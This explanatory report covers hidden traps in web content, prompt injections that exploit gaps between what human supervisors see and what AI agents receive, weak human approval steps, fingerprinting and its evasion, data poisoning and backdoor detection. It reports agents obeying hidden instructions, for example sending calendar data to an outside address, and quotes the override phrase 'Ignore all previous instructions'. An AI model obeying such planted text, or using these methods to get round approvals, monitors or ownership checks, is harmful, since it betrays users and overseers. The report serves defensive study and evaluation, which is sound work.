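An author with a single trap can't reliably detect whether a model was trained on it if the trap's AUC is 0.75, though Meeus and colleagues describe such traps as reliably detectable. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of models not trained on the trap would catch only about 24% of those that were. Combining 12 different traps, each repeated 1,000 times, could raise the detection rate to about 83% and lower the false positive rate to 1%, if the traps' scores were independent.

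A positive result can still be strong evidence, because the author can choose the trap at random. Suppose an author generates 100 sequences, publishes one at random and keeps 99 private. If a model never saw any of them, the published one has only a 1% chance of ranking as the most familiar. But a positive result does not show where the developer got the text, which may have come from someone else's copy. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not reveal.

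### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Developers often remove repeated text from training data. Most compare whole documents, which doesn't remove the traps, but some also delete repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. If such a deletion left only one copy of a 100-token trap, the AUC would fall to about 0.55.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that the copies do not have to be identical. They fine-tuned the same model on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a different trap. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced, and 0.59 with a single copy. Software that looks for exact matches can miss such variants. Ten copies were enough because the fine-tuning used so little text, but probably would not be in a training set of trillions of tokens.

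### What a silent trap shows

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a developer used an author's text. If the trap catches a share d of developers who used it and wrongly accuses a share f of those who did not, then:

P(used | silent) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose p is 50%. With the single trap above, a positive result raises the probability to 83%, but a negative result lowers it only to 44%. With 12 traps, negative results from all of them would lower it to 15%.

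This calculation requires knowing d, which an author usually doesn't. The author would detect nothing if a developer never used the book, but also if the developer removed duplicates before training on it. AI Labyrinth has the same problem, because nobody has published its detection rate. A website owner who sees no crawlers in the maze can't tell whether few crawlers visited the site or many visited and avoided the maze.

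### Screen readers and search engines

Blind people's screen readers read out the text, links and buttons listed in a page's accessibility tree. Some ways of hiding an element also remove it from this tree, but others, such as making it transparent, leave it there, so a screen reader may announce a link or checkbox that nobody can see.

Cloudflare says human visitors would never see or click its hidden links, but it does not mention screen readers. Sending the links only to suspected scrapers limits any harm, but behavioural scoring may wrongly flag people who navigate by keyboard, who might then receive the links. There seem to be no published tests of how these traps affect blind users. A badly hidden copyright trap could be far worse than a stray link, because a screen reader would take more than six hours to read aloud 1,000 copies of a 100-token sequence.

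Cloudflare marks its generated pages so that search engines don't list them, and hides the links to those pages from crawlers it has verified. An author who hides copyright traps on a personal website has no such safeguards. Google's spam policies forbid hiding text to manipulate search rankings, and an automated check may flag the traps even though they have another purpose.

### Agents that work for people

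More than half the traffic to websites that use Cloudflare is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Many of these agents act on behalf of users. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for search bots, agents and training crawlers, but site owners must first work out which kind of visitor they have. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) acknowledges that site owners often see only an intermediary and not the user.

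An agent booking a flight has little reason to follow links about unrelated science. If it did, other sites could block it too, because Cloudflare uses the details it records to protect every customer that blocks AI bots. Hidden form fields are a greater risk, since an agent may try to fill in every field it finds.

### Agents that see the page as people do

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents 40 times each on an online survey containing hidden traps. Five agents read only the page's code, while the other four also used screenshots.

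One of the six hidden instructions caught all five code-reading agents every time, although the researchers had told them to ignore embedded commands. It never caught the four agents that used screenshots. The other five instructions succeeded only once in 1,800 chances. The instructions differed in wording and position as well as in how the researchers hid them, so the experiment doesn't show why one worked so much better than the rest.

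Screenshots gave less protection against an invisible checkbox. Agents that read the page's code without screenshots ticked it in 50% to 95% of runs. Among agents that had both, GPT Agent ticked it in 3%, Perplexity Comet in 15%, Manus in 58% and Browser Use in 100%. These agents could see the page as a person does, but they sometimes acted on its code.

An agent that used only screenshots would not detect any of these hidden traps. For other agents, designers could try putting traps in the accessibility tree, which some agents use to navigate pages. *AgentLSD* (2026) lists accessibility labels as one possible place for a trap. But a screen reader would read the same labels aloud, and hiding the trap from blind users would also hide it from any agent that relies on the tree.

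Crawlers will probably keep encountering hidden links for some time, because displaying billions of pages takes much more computing power than downloading their code. Hidden copyright traps are more vulnerable, because developers usually extract a page's main text before training and could discard the trap with everything else, even though Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common type of crawler collects text from an invisible part of a page. A trap in the visible text would survive that step, but readers would have to put up with it.

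## Content an AI agent reads and its human supervisor cannot see

Many AI agents can send email, change files or spend money, and a common safeguard is to require a person's approval first. The person usually decides after looking at the page, image or message the agent is working on. An attacker can get around this safeguard by hiding an instruction in that material. In 2025, researchers at three companies published demonstrations of this, each using a different gap between what the screen shows and what the model receives.

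### Images that change when they shrink

When software shrinks a large image for a model, neighbouring pixels merge. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare an image so that readable text appears only in the smaller version. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The model received a smaller version that the user never saw. This version contained an instruction, and the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address without asking for approval.

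Trail of Bits, a security company, also hid text from users of Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark agent service, and Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture rather than the smaller version the model received. The company published no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often.

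AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned* reports that Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because users had to override safety settings for the attack to succeed. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier, a service that connects the agent to other apps, and that this configuration approved every action automatically. Both statements can be true, since a user who accepted Zapier's defaults would have switched off Google's protection, perhaps without realising it.

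Google's reply also addresses only the data theft. Automatic approval explains why the agent acted without asking, but not why the model received a different picture from the one users saw.

### Faint text in screenshots

Rilla and colleagues found in their survey experiment that agents that look at screenshots avoid many kinds of hidden text. But these agents can still pick up text that people overlook. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an example in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In the demonstration, the page included an image containing an instruction so close in colour to its background that a person would hardly notice it. Comet extracted the text and gave it to the model with the user's question, without marking which was which. The model then followed the instruction using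 the browser's tools.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and, as they say in *Agentic Browser Security*, was developing its own agent. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply or fix, and Brave gives no success rate for the attack. Brave had an interest in publicising a rival's flaws, but an audit by Trail of Bits found four other prompt injection techniques that could make Comet hand over private Gmail data.

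Brave also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed plainly visible ones. It followed them as soon as a user asked it to open the page, before the user could read anything. Like the peer-review canary, this attack works because the model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process, so Fellou's users would have been at risk even without a perceptual gap.

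### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that take up no space on a screen but that a program may still pass to a model. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* recounts how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used such characters against Microsoft's Copilot in 2024.

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported a similar problem to Google. In one test, a calendar showed an event titled "Meeting.", but Gemini read the title out as "Meeting. It is optional." According to his own account, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, published by vict0ni, hidden text could also replace the organiser's name, the description and the link to join. The attack worked without the user accepting the invitation.

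Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, while Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot were not. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* attributes the difference to software that cleans the text before the model receives it.

Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving people, and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Someone who can see a false name has a chance to question it, although Google is right that people also fall for fake invitations they can read. Here the false name came from the user's own assistant. Removing the characters would stop Gemini from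 reporting details that the calendar doesn't show, though it would not stop social engineering in general.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models obey invisible text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, of which GPT-5.2 was the newest, produced 8,308 answers, including some to ordinary questions for comparison. The models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools and no hint that anything was hidden. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both the tool and an explanation of how to decode the text, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

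The highest rates measure what models can do when someone tells them to look. An attacker who controls only a web page can't normally add that to the agent's instructions, so the 0% to 11% range is closer to the everyday risk. The hidden instruction was also harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse it.

In Graves's tests, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 43.7% without the typical attack wording "Ignore all previous instructions" and 59.6% with it. The full explanation may account for the rise, because every test with the wording included it and some of the tests without the wording did not. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 32.0% to 23.9% when the wording and full explanation were both present, which suggests that it had learned some resistance to such wording.

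Better resistance to prompt injection can give attackers more reason to use invisible text. When the payments company Block tested its own agent, goose, it found that newer models kept to their task so well that only a long injection would work. Anyone who opened the calendar invitation containing it would have noticed it, so the testers turned to invisible characters to hide it.

### Why approval can fail

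A confirmation box cannot protect the user when the agent takes no action that needs approval. For example, when Gemini named a false organiser for a meeting, the danger was that the user would believe this and join.

In other cases, the action looks reasonable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a later attack by Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent was asked to summarise a web page. It downloaded an archive from the site, refused to run an unknown program inside it, and wrote its own small script to read the contents. But running that script also ran a file Rehberger had planted. A person asked to approve the script would have seen harmless code written by their own agent.

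Claude Code would not necessarily have asked anyone for approval, because since mid-August 2026 it has by default used an automatic safety check instead of approval prompts. Approval steps can also be flawed. Trail of Bits reports bypassing them in three agent platforms to run commands on the user's computer.

People also stop paying attention if they have to approve too many requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

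If an injection takes control of an agent with probability m, and the user approves a share q of the harmful actions that result, then:

P(harm) = m × q

If m is 2% and q is 50%, 1% of attempts cause harm. But an attacker who knows that a person will check can choose an action that looks routine. This pushes q towards 100%, so the approval step adds almost no protection.

### When approval helps

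Requiring human approval is most useful when people can judge an action without relying on the material that prompted it. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the picture looked harmless, but a request to send calendar entries to an unfamiliar address would have looked suspicious even to a user who had not found the hidden text.

The approval request has to name the actual recipient, the data and any payment. Ordinary software should take these details from the command that is about to run, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may also describe its action misleadingly. Nothing the agent reads should be able to change the approval settings.

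Limiting how often an agent asks for approval also helps. If an agent can read files freely but must ask before sending them to anyone new, its user will see few enough requests to consider each one. This doesn't help much with actions that only an expert could assess, such as running a long script.

### Showing people what the model received

Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview whenever software alters an image before the model receives it. In the Gemini CLI case, a preview would have revealed the instruction. For invisible characters, a program could display a warning or a readable version of the hidden text.

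A preview would have been less useful in Comet, because the user would overlook the faint writing even in a screenshot identical to the model's. To reveal the writing, Comet would have had to list the text it had extracted from the image.

This defence also depends on people checking the preview. Someone who uploads one picture may do so, but nobody will check the hundreds of pages an agent might read during a long task. There seem to be no published tests of how often users notice an injection in a preview.

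### Cleaning the input

Removing invisible characters works no matter how closely people are paying attention or how well the model resists instructions. But Graves warns that deleting them all would break some emoji and text in several Indian scripts, and suggests removing only the patterns that attackers use. Attackers can then look for patterns that the filter does not cover. In January 2026, FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* described text hidden inside an ordinary-looking emoji.

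Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. It considers looking for a safer way to shrink images a weak defence, since attackers can adapt to different methods. Other conversions may carry the same risk. The researchers' talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to audio processing.

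Cleaning cannot remove an instruction written in ordinary visible words, like those that Fellou followed, without also removing text the user may need.

### Separating instructions from data

Chaikin and Sahib trace all the browser attacks they found to a failure to keep the user's request separate from untrusted web content. This is hard to fix inside a model, because the request and the web page reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to obey only the user, but it may still make mistakes.

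A stricter approach divides the work between two models. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had one model write a plan based only on the user's request. A second model read the untrusted material but could not use tools, and ordinary software checked where the data could go. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing protection against certain attacks. An unprotected system completed 84%.

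Such a design can stop a web page from determining the agent's actions, but the agent could still report false information it reads, such as the false organiser in the calendar example.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Limits on an agent's powers reduce the damage even when an injection succeeds unnoticed. The developer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing, so that an agent reading a stranger's page isn't also logged in to the user's bank.

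Removing one of an agent's abilities makes it less useful. An assistant that answers email needs to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies, which is the combination Willison warned about. For such an agent, restricting replies to known addresses may be more realistic than removing an ability altogether.

### How resistant models had become by late 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report of test results from February 2026, gives success rates for repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed.

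Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on programming tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, The Decoder gives these success rates after 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
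| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack on browser agents in 129 scenarios. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In October 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against instructions in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages and email.

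A model can still be vulnerable even if no attack in a test succeeds. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Attackers can also choose scenarios unlike any in the test. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack Claude Code's automatic safety check in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Rehberger's attack later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials, according to Heaton.

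Other outside tests found weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them, but one working attack is enough to show that the model isn't immune. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, which concluded that only 11% would withstand one hostile document. Those results came out in June, before some of the best models were released, and an agent's security also depends on its tools and permissions.

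Training on more attacks does not always help. In research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly variations on one idea, which would also make it a less demanding test than its size suggests.

### Why a low success rate still matters

An attacker can reach many agents at once. If a million agents read a page containing an injection that works 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack about 1,000 of them.

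Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, though not always as fast as the formula for independent attempts predicts. With a 17.8% success rate per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have reached a 78.6% chance of at least one success after about eight attempts, but the actual attacks needed up to 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, as with the CAPTCHA families that GPT-5.2 tried.

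An average attack success rate of 2% can understate the risk. It could mean that every attack works one time in 50, or that one attack in 50 works every time. In the second case, an attacker can test many attacks on a private copy of the agent and put only the one that works on a page. People whose agents read that page would then face a risk far above 2%.

A single successful attack can also do much more damage than getting past a CAPTCHA, which usually gains the attacker one account. Someone who hijacks an email assistant may obtain years of private messages.

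Attackers often risk little if an attempt fails, because the user cannot see the hidden text and has no reason to report it. Software that removes invisible characters could also alert the user or the company when it finds them, even if the attack fails.

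## Secret triggers in models: ownership marks, alarms and attacks

A hidden instruction works on a model that has already been trained, but a backdoor trigger works only if the model learned to respond to it during training. The trigger may be a phrase, a picture or a small pattern of pixels. People who come across it find it odd or unremarkable, but the model gives the response its trainer linked to it.

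### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, define a backdoor by two conditions. Let f(x) be the right answer to an input x, M(x) the model's answer, T a small secret set of triggers, and b(x) the wrong answer chosen for each trigger. For some small error rate ε:

P(M(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for ordinary inputs

P(M(x) ≠ b(x)) ≤ ε for inputs in T

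A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on every benchmark, because no benchmark contains the trigger. Testers also can't find the trigger by trying every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ phrases of ten tokens.

Model owners, defenders and attackers have all used this mechanism.

### Proving who trained a model

Someone who copies a trained model can sell it as their own work. Adi and colleagues proposed using a backdoor to prove where a model came from. They took 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained image-recognition networks on them along with ordinary photographs. These marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 images. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of the images when there were ten possible labels and 1% when there were 100 labels, roughly what guessing would give. Marking a network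 changed its accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than half a percentage point.

To make the proof convincing, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them. In a dispute, the owner reveals the images and labels to a judge, who checks that they match the commitment and that the labels are not simply the correct answers. The judge then runs the images through the suspect model. If the model gives nearly all the assigned labels, the owner's claim succeeds.

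Without the commitment, anyone with a copy of a model could show it 100 strange images, write down its answers and claim to have chosen them in advance. With it, a false claimant has to guess the answers. If there are ten labels and each guess is independent, the probability of getting at least 90 of 100 right is:

Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 90 to 100, ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸

The guesses may not be quite independent, but the probability is so small that this hardly matters.

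The mark lasted best when the owner included it from the start of training. Networks marked this way kept it through four kinds of fine-tuning, while those marked after their main training lost much of it in at least one. Proving ownership reveals the secret images, and anyone who sees them can retrain a copy to remove the mark, so Adi and colleagues also sketch a version in which the owner never has to reveal the images.

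### Fingerprints in language models

The equivalent for a language model is a fingerprint, a secret question with an unusual answer. A company that has released a model under a licence may suspect that a website is running it without permission. The company can't see inside the website's system, but it can ask the secret question.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, stored 24,576 fingerprints in a model with 8 billion parameters without much effect on its benchmark scores. Each fingerprint paired a question in ordinary English with a sensible but unlikely one-word answer, picked at random from three candidates. Earlier methods had managed a few hundred fingerprints at most before the model got noticeably worse or the questions became easy to spot. When the researchers stored 8,192 fingerprints and then fine-tuned the model on other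 data, more than 60% survived.

An unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the word that the owner picked. If the owner tests M fingerprints and claims the model when more than m match, then:

P(false claim) ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 200 questions and a threshold of 100 matches, this probability is at most one in 67,000. A fine-tuned copy that kept 60% of its fingerprints would still exceed the threshold more than 99% of the time.

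Owners need so many fingerprints because each one may work only once. After a check, the website's operator knows the questions and can block them and warn others. At 200 questions per check, 8,192 fingerprints would last 40 checks.

An owner can also put a different selection of fingerprints in each customer's copy to find out who leaked it. Customers might compare their copies to find the differences. In tests with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, the method nearly always identified one of the three if the owner had created more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

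Fingerprints also survived fairly well in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), where most of the marked models kept theirs after fine-tuning on either of two datasets. But *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes that many fingerprinting methods can weaken when someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it, merges it with another or changes its instructions. People do all of these for legitimate reasons unrelated to fingerprints.

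### When the thief knows about fingerprints

Fingerprints do much worse against an adaptive attacker. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods against someone who runs a stolen model and knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the secret questions. For eight methods, the attacker made every fingerprint check fail while keeping the model useful to customers. One of the eight, which Nasery had helped design, can store 24,576 fingerprints, so having a large supply doesn't prevent this attack.

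The attacker made 94% of checks fail for the ninth method and 65% for the tenth. The tenth relies on a statistical bias rather than memorised answers. It teaches the model to favour certain words slightly when a question concerns a chosen subject, such as health, and the owner looks for that bias in the answers. Under attack, 35% of answers still showed a bias that unmarked text would show only 1% of the time. An owner who asked 20 questions could expect about seven such answers from a stolen copy and 0.2 from an unrelated model, so this method could probably still prove ownership.

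It has other weaknesses, though. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which introduced this approach, acknowledges that an attacker who learns the subject could block all questions about it, but would then lose customers who want to ask them. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) found that the original tests had understated how much the bias harms the model's writing on that subject.

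An attacker's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on how much they know. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested its own method against three attackers. The first had the secret prompts and expected answers and could escape detection completely. The second knew the method but not the expected answers and succeeded much less often, and the third knew only the general idea and almost always failed. These attackers tried to remove the fingerprint from the model, whereas those in the ten-method test could also interfere with the model's answers.

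An owner who can examine the suspect model's internal calculations has a stronger test. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on these calculations. An attacker who knew the whole procedure trained two models to evade it, but both remained recognisable on 200 private test inputs. However, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that such tests can't be used on a service that returns only text, and a thief has no reason to provide anything else.

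### A planted weakness as an alarm

A defender can also plant a trigger for attackers to find. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed this as a defence against adversarial perturbations. The researchers presented the work at a security conference in 2020, and some of them later built Glaze and Nightshade.

The researchers trained each model to link a secret pattern, called a trapdoor, to a wrong answer. The trapdoor acts as a shortcut that an attacker searching for a perturbation is likely to find before any natural weakness. The resulting picture then produces almost the same internal activity as the trapdoor. If g(x) is the list of numbers that the model computes from a picture x, and S is the average list for pictures containing the trapdoor, the detector raises an alarm when:

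cos(g(x), S) > threshold

The cosine is close to 1 when two lists have nearly the same pattern. The detector caught at least 94% of attacks of six standard kinds, and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pictures, in tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. The models in these tests had a trapdoor for every possible answer.

These attackers did not know about the trapdoors. The researchers also reported that the defence withstood several attacks that took it into account. They then gave their code to Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher known for breaking such defences. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that reduced the detection rate to 0%, even with the detector set to flag 10% of ordinary pictures. The work took two and a half hours from first opening the code. A version of the attack also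 worked without knowledge of S.

Shan and colleagues reported the break in their final paper and added randomness and extra trapdoors, which seemed to help. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues defeated a version of the defence that included the randomness. With the detector set to the usual 5% false-positive rate, their best attack succeeded every time, whereas attacks in the original tests succeeded 2% of the time. The designers of the defence confirmed that the altered pictures escaped their detector.

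The trapdoor worked only if attackers used the search methods its designers expected. An attacker who also searched for pictures that would not trigger the alarm went undetected.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Attackers may be able to plant a trigger in a model by publishing text that its developer later collects for training. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

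In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to random text to the training data. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish.

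The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already indicates noticeably worse writing, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter one. If the attack had needed the same percentage in both, it would have required about 5,400 documents for the larger model.

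Nightshade, by contrast, needs more altered pictures as the number of ordinary pictures of related subjects grows. This is probably because it has to change what a model associates with a common word such as "dog", and thousands of ordinary pictures reinforce the existing association. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so little counteracts the poisoned documents.

### What the poisoning study did not show

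Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant and measure, and its appearance shows that something is wrong. The study did not plant any behaviour as complicated as an agent secretly taking harmful actions in certain situations. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training.

Another of the study's experiments made a model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. A different one poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, so that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful requests only when they included the trigger. There too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to a company's fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than it is to publish text on the public web.

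Souly and colleagues also did not test models as large as today's leading commercial ones, or whether a trigger planted in the initial training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger.

An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was already a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on the developer being able to find a trigger.

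### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose an ordinary model M becomes a backdoored model M′ that behaves as follows:

M′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature

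M′(x) = M(x), otherwise

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models disagree. Cryptographers believe that forgery is practically impossible for standard signature schemes. If they are right, no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor.

This proof covers testers who can only query the model. Someone who could read the model's internal calculations might notice that part of it was checking signatures. A second proof covers that case for a simpler kind of model, which learns from randomly generated features of its input. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone with the finished model and all its training data can't detect the tampering.

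The second proof does not cover today's large language models. Neither proof shows that backdoors planted through poisoned documents are undetectable, because an attacker who only publishes text on the web can't build a signature check into a model or choose its random numbers.

### Methods that recover triggers

A model backdoored through poisoned data often memorises the poisoned examples, including the trigger, which gives inspectors a way to find the backdoor. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner gets a model to produce text freely, looks for recurring fragments, and checks which of them have an unusual effect on the model. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed response, and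 wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies more than a fixed response.

The scanner may do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely produced texts had anything to do with the subject. The paper's own method ranked that text second, but the texts it ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The Harry Potter text would not have set off the backdoor, because it mentioned the subject without sounding obsessive. An inspector would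 have had a useful clue, but would still have had to work out the trigger.

Short triggers are easier to find. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines small add-ons for image generators by trying every token in the vocabulary. It recovered single-token triggers exactly and found pieces of longer ones. Most of these pieces, and many similar tokens, also set off the backdoor, so the search did not need the complete phrase. However, an attacker can train a model not to react to pieces of a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes tests with triggers made of two phrases in different places, where neither phrase has any effect alone.

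Knowing the trigger may not be enough to remove the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they meet a known trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off those patterns rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. The patterns could therefore be used to raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but not to reliably prevent the response.

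The proofs don't contradict the scanners' test results, because the scanners were tested on backdoors made by common methods, while the proofs concern an attacker who designs a backdoor to be undetectable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. A clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3% if the backdoor would be of the kind Microsoft's scanner caught in 36 of 41 cases, but leaves it at 10% if the backdoor would be undetectable.

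Better scanners would also make ownership marks less secure, since most of these marks are backdoors too. A thief could use a scanner to look for them, and a buyer who found one might not know whether the owner or an attacker had planted it.

### Traits passed on through meaningless data

Inspecting training data is even harder when the data contains no trigger and nothing that looks suspicious. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal such as the cat, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Its output looked like "845, 778, 982" and never mentioned the animal. A second model, the student, was trained only on these numbers, yet it sometimes named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

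The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group then found it in a small Gemma model. In a larger replication, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher told to love cats. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same numbers named it in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

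A simplified case explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin as identical copies, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change δ to its parameters. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated data. If J describes how each parameter affects those outputs and η is the size of the step, the student's parameters change by ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives:

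δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data moves the student partly in the direction of the trait or not at all. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models start from different parameters.

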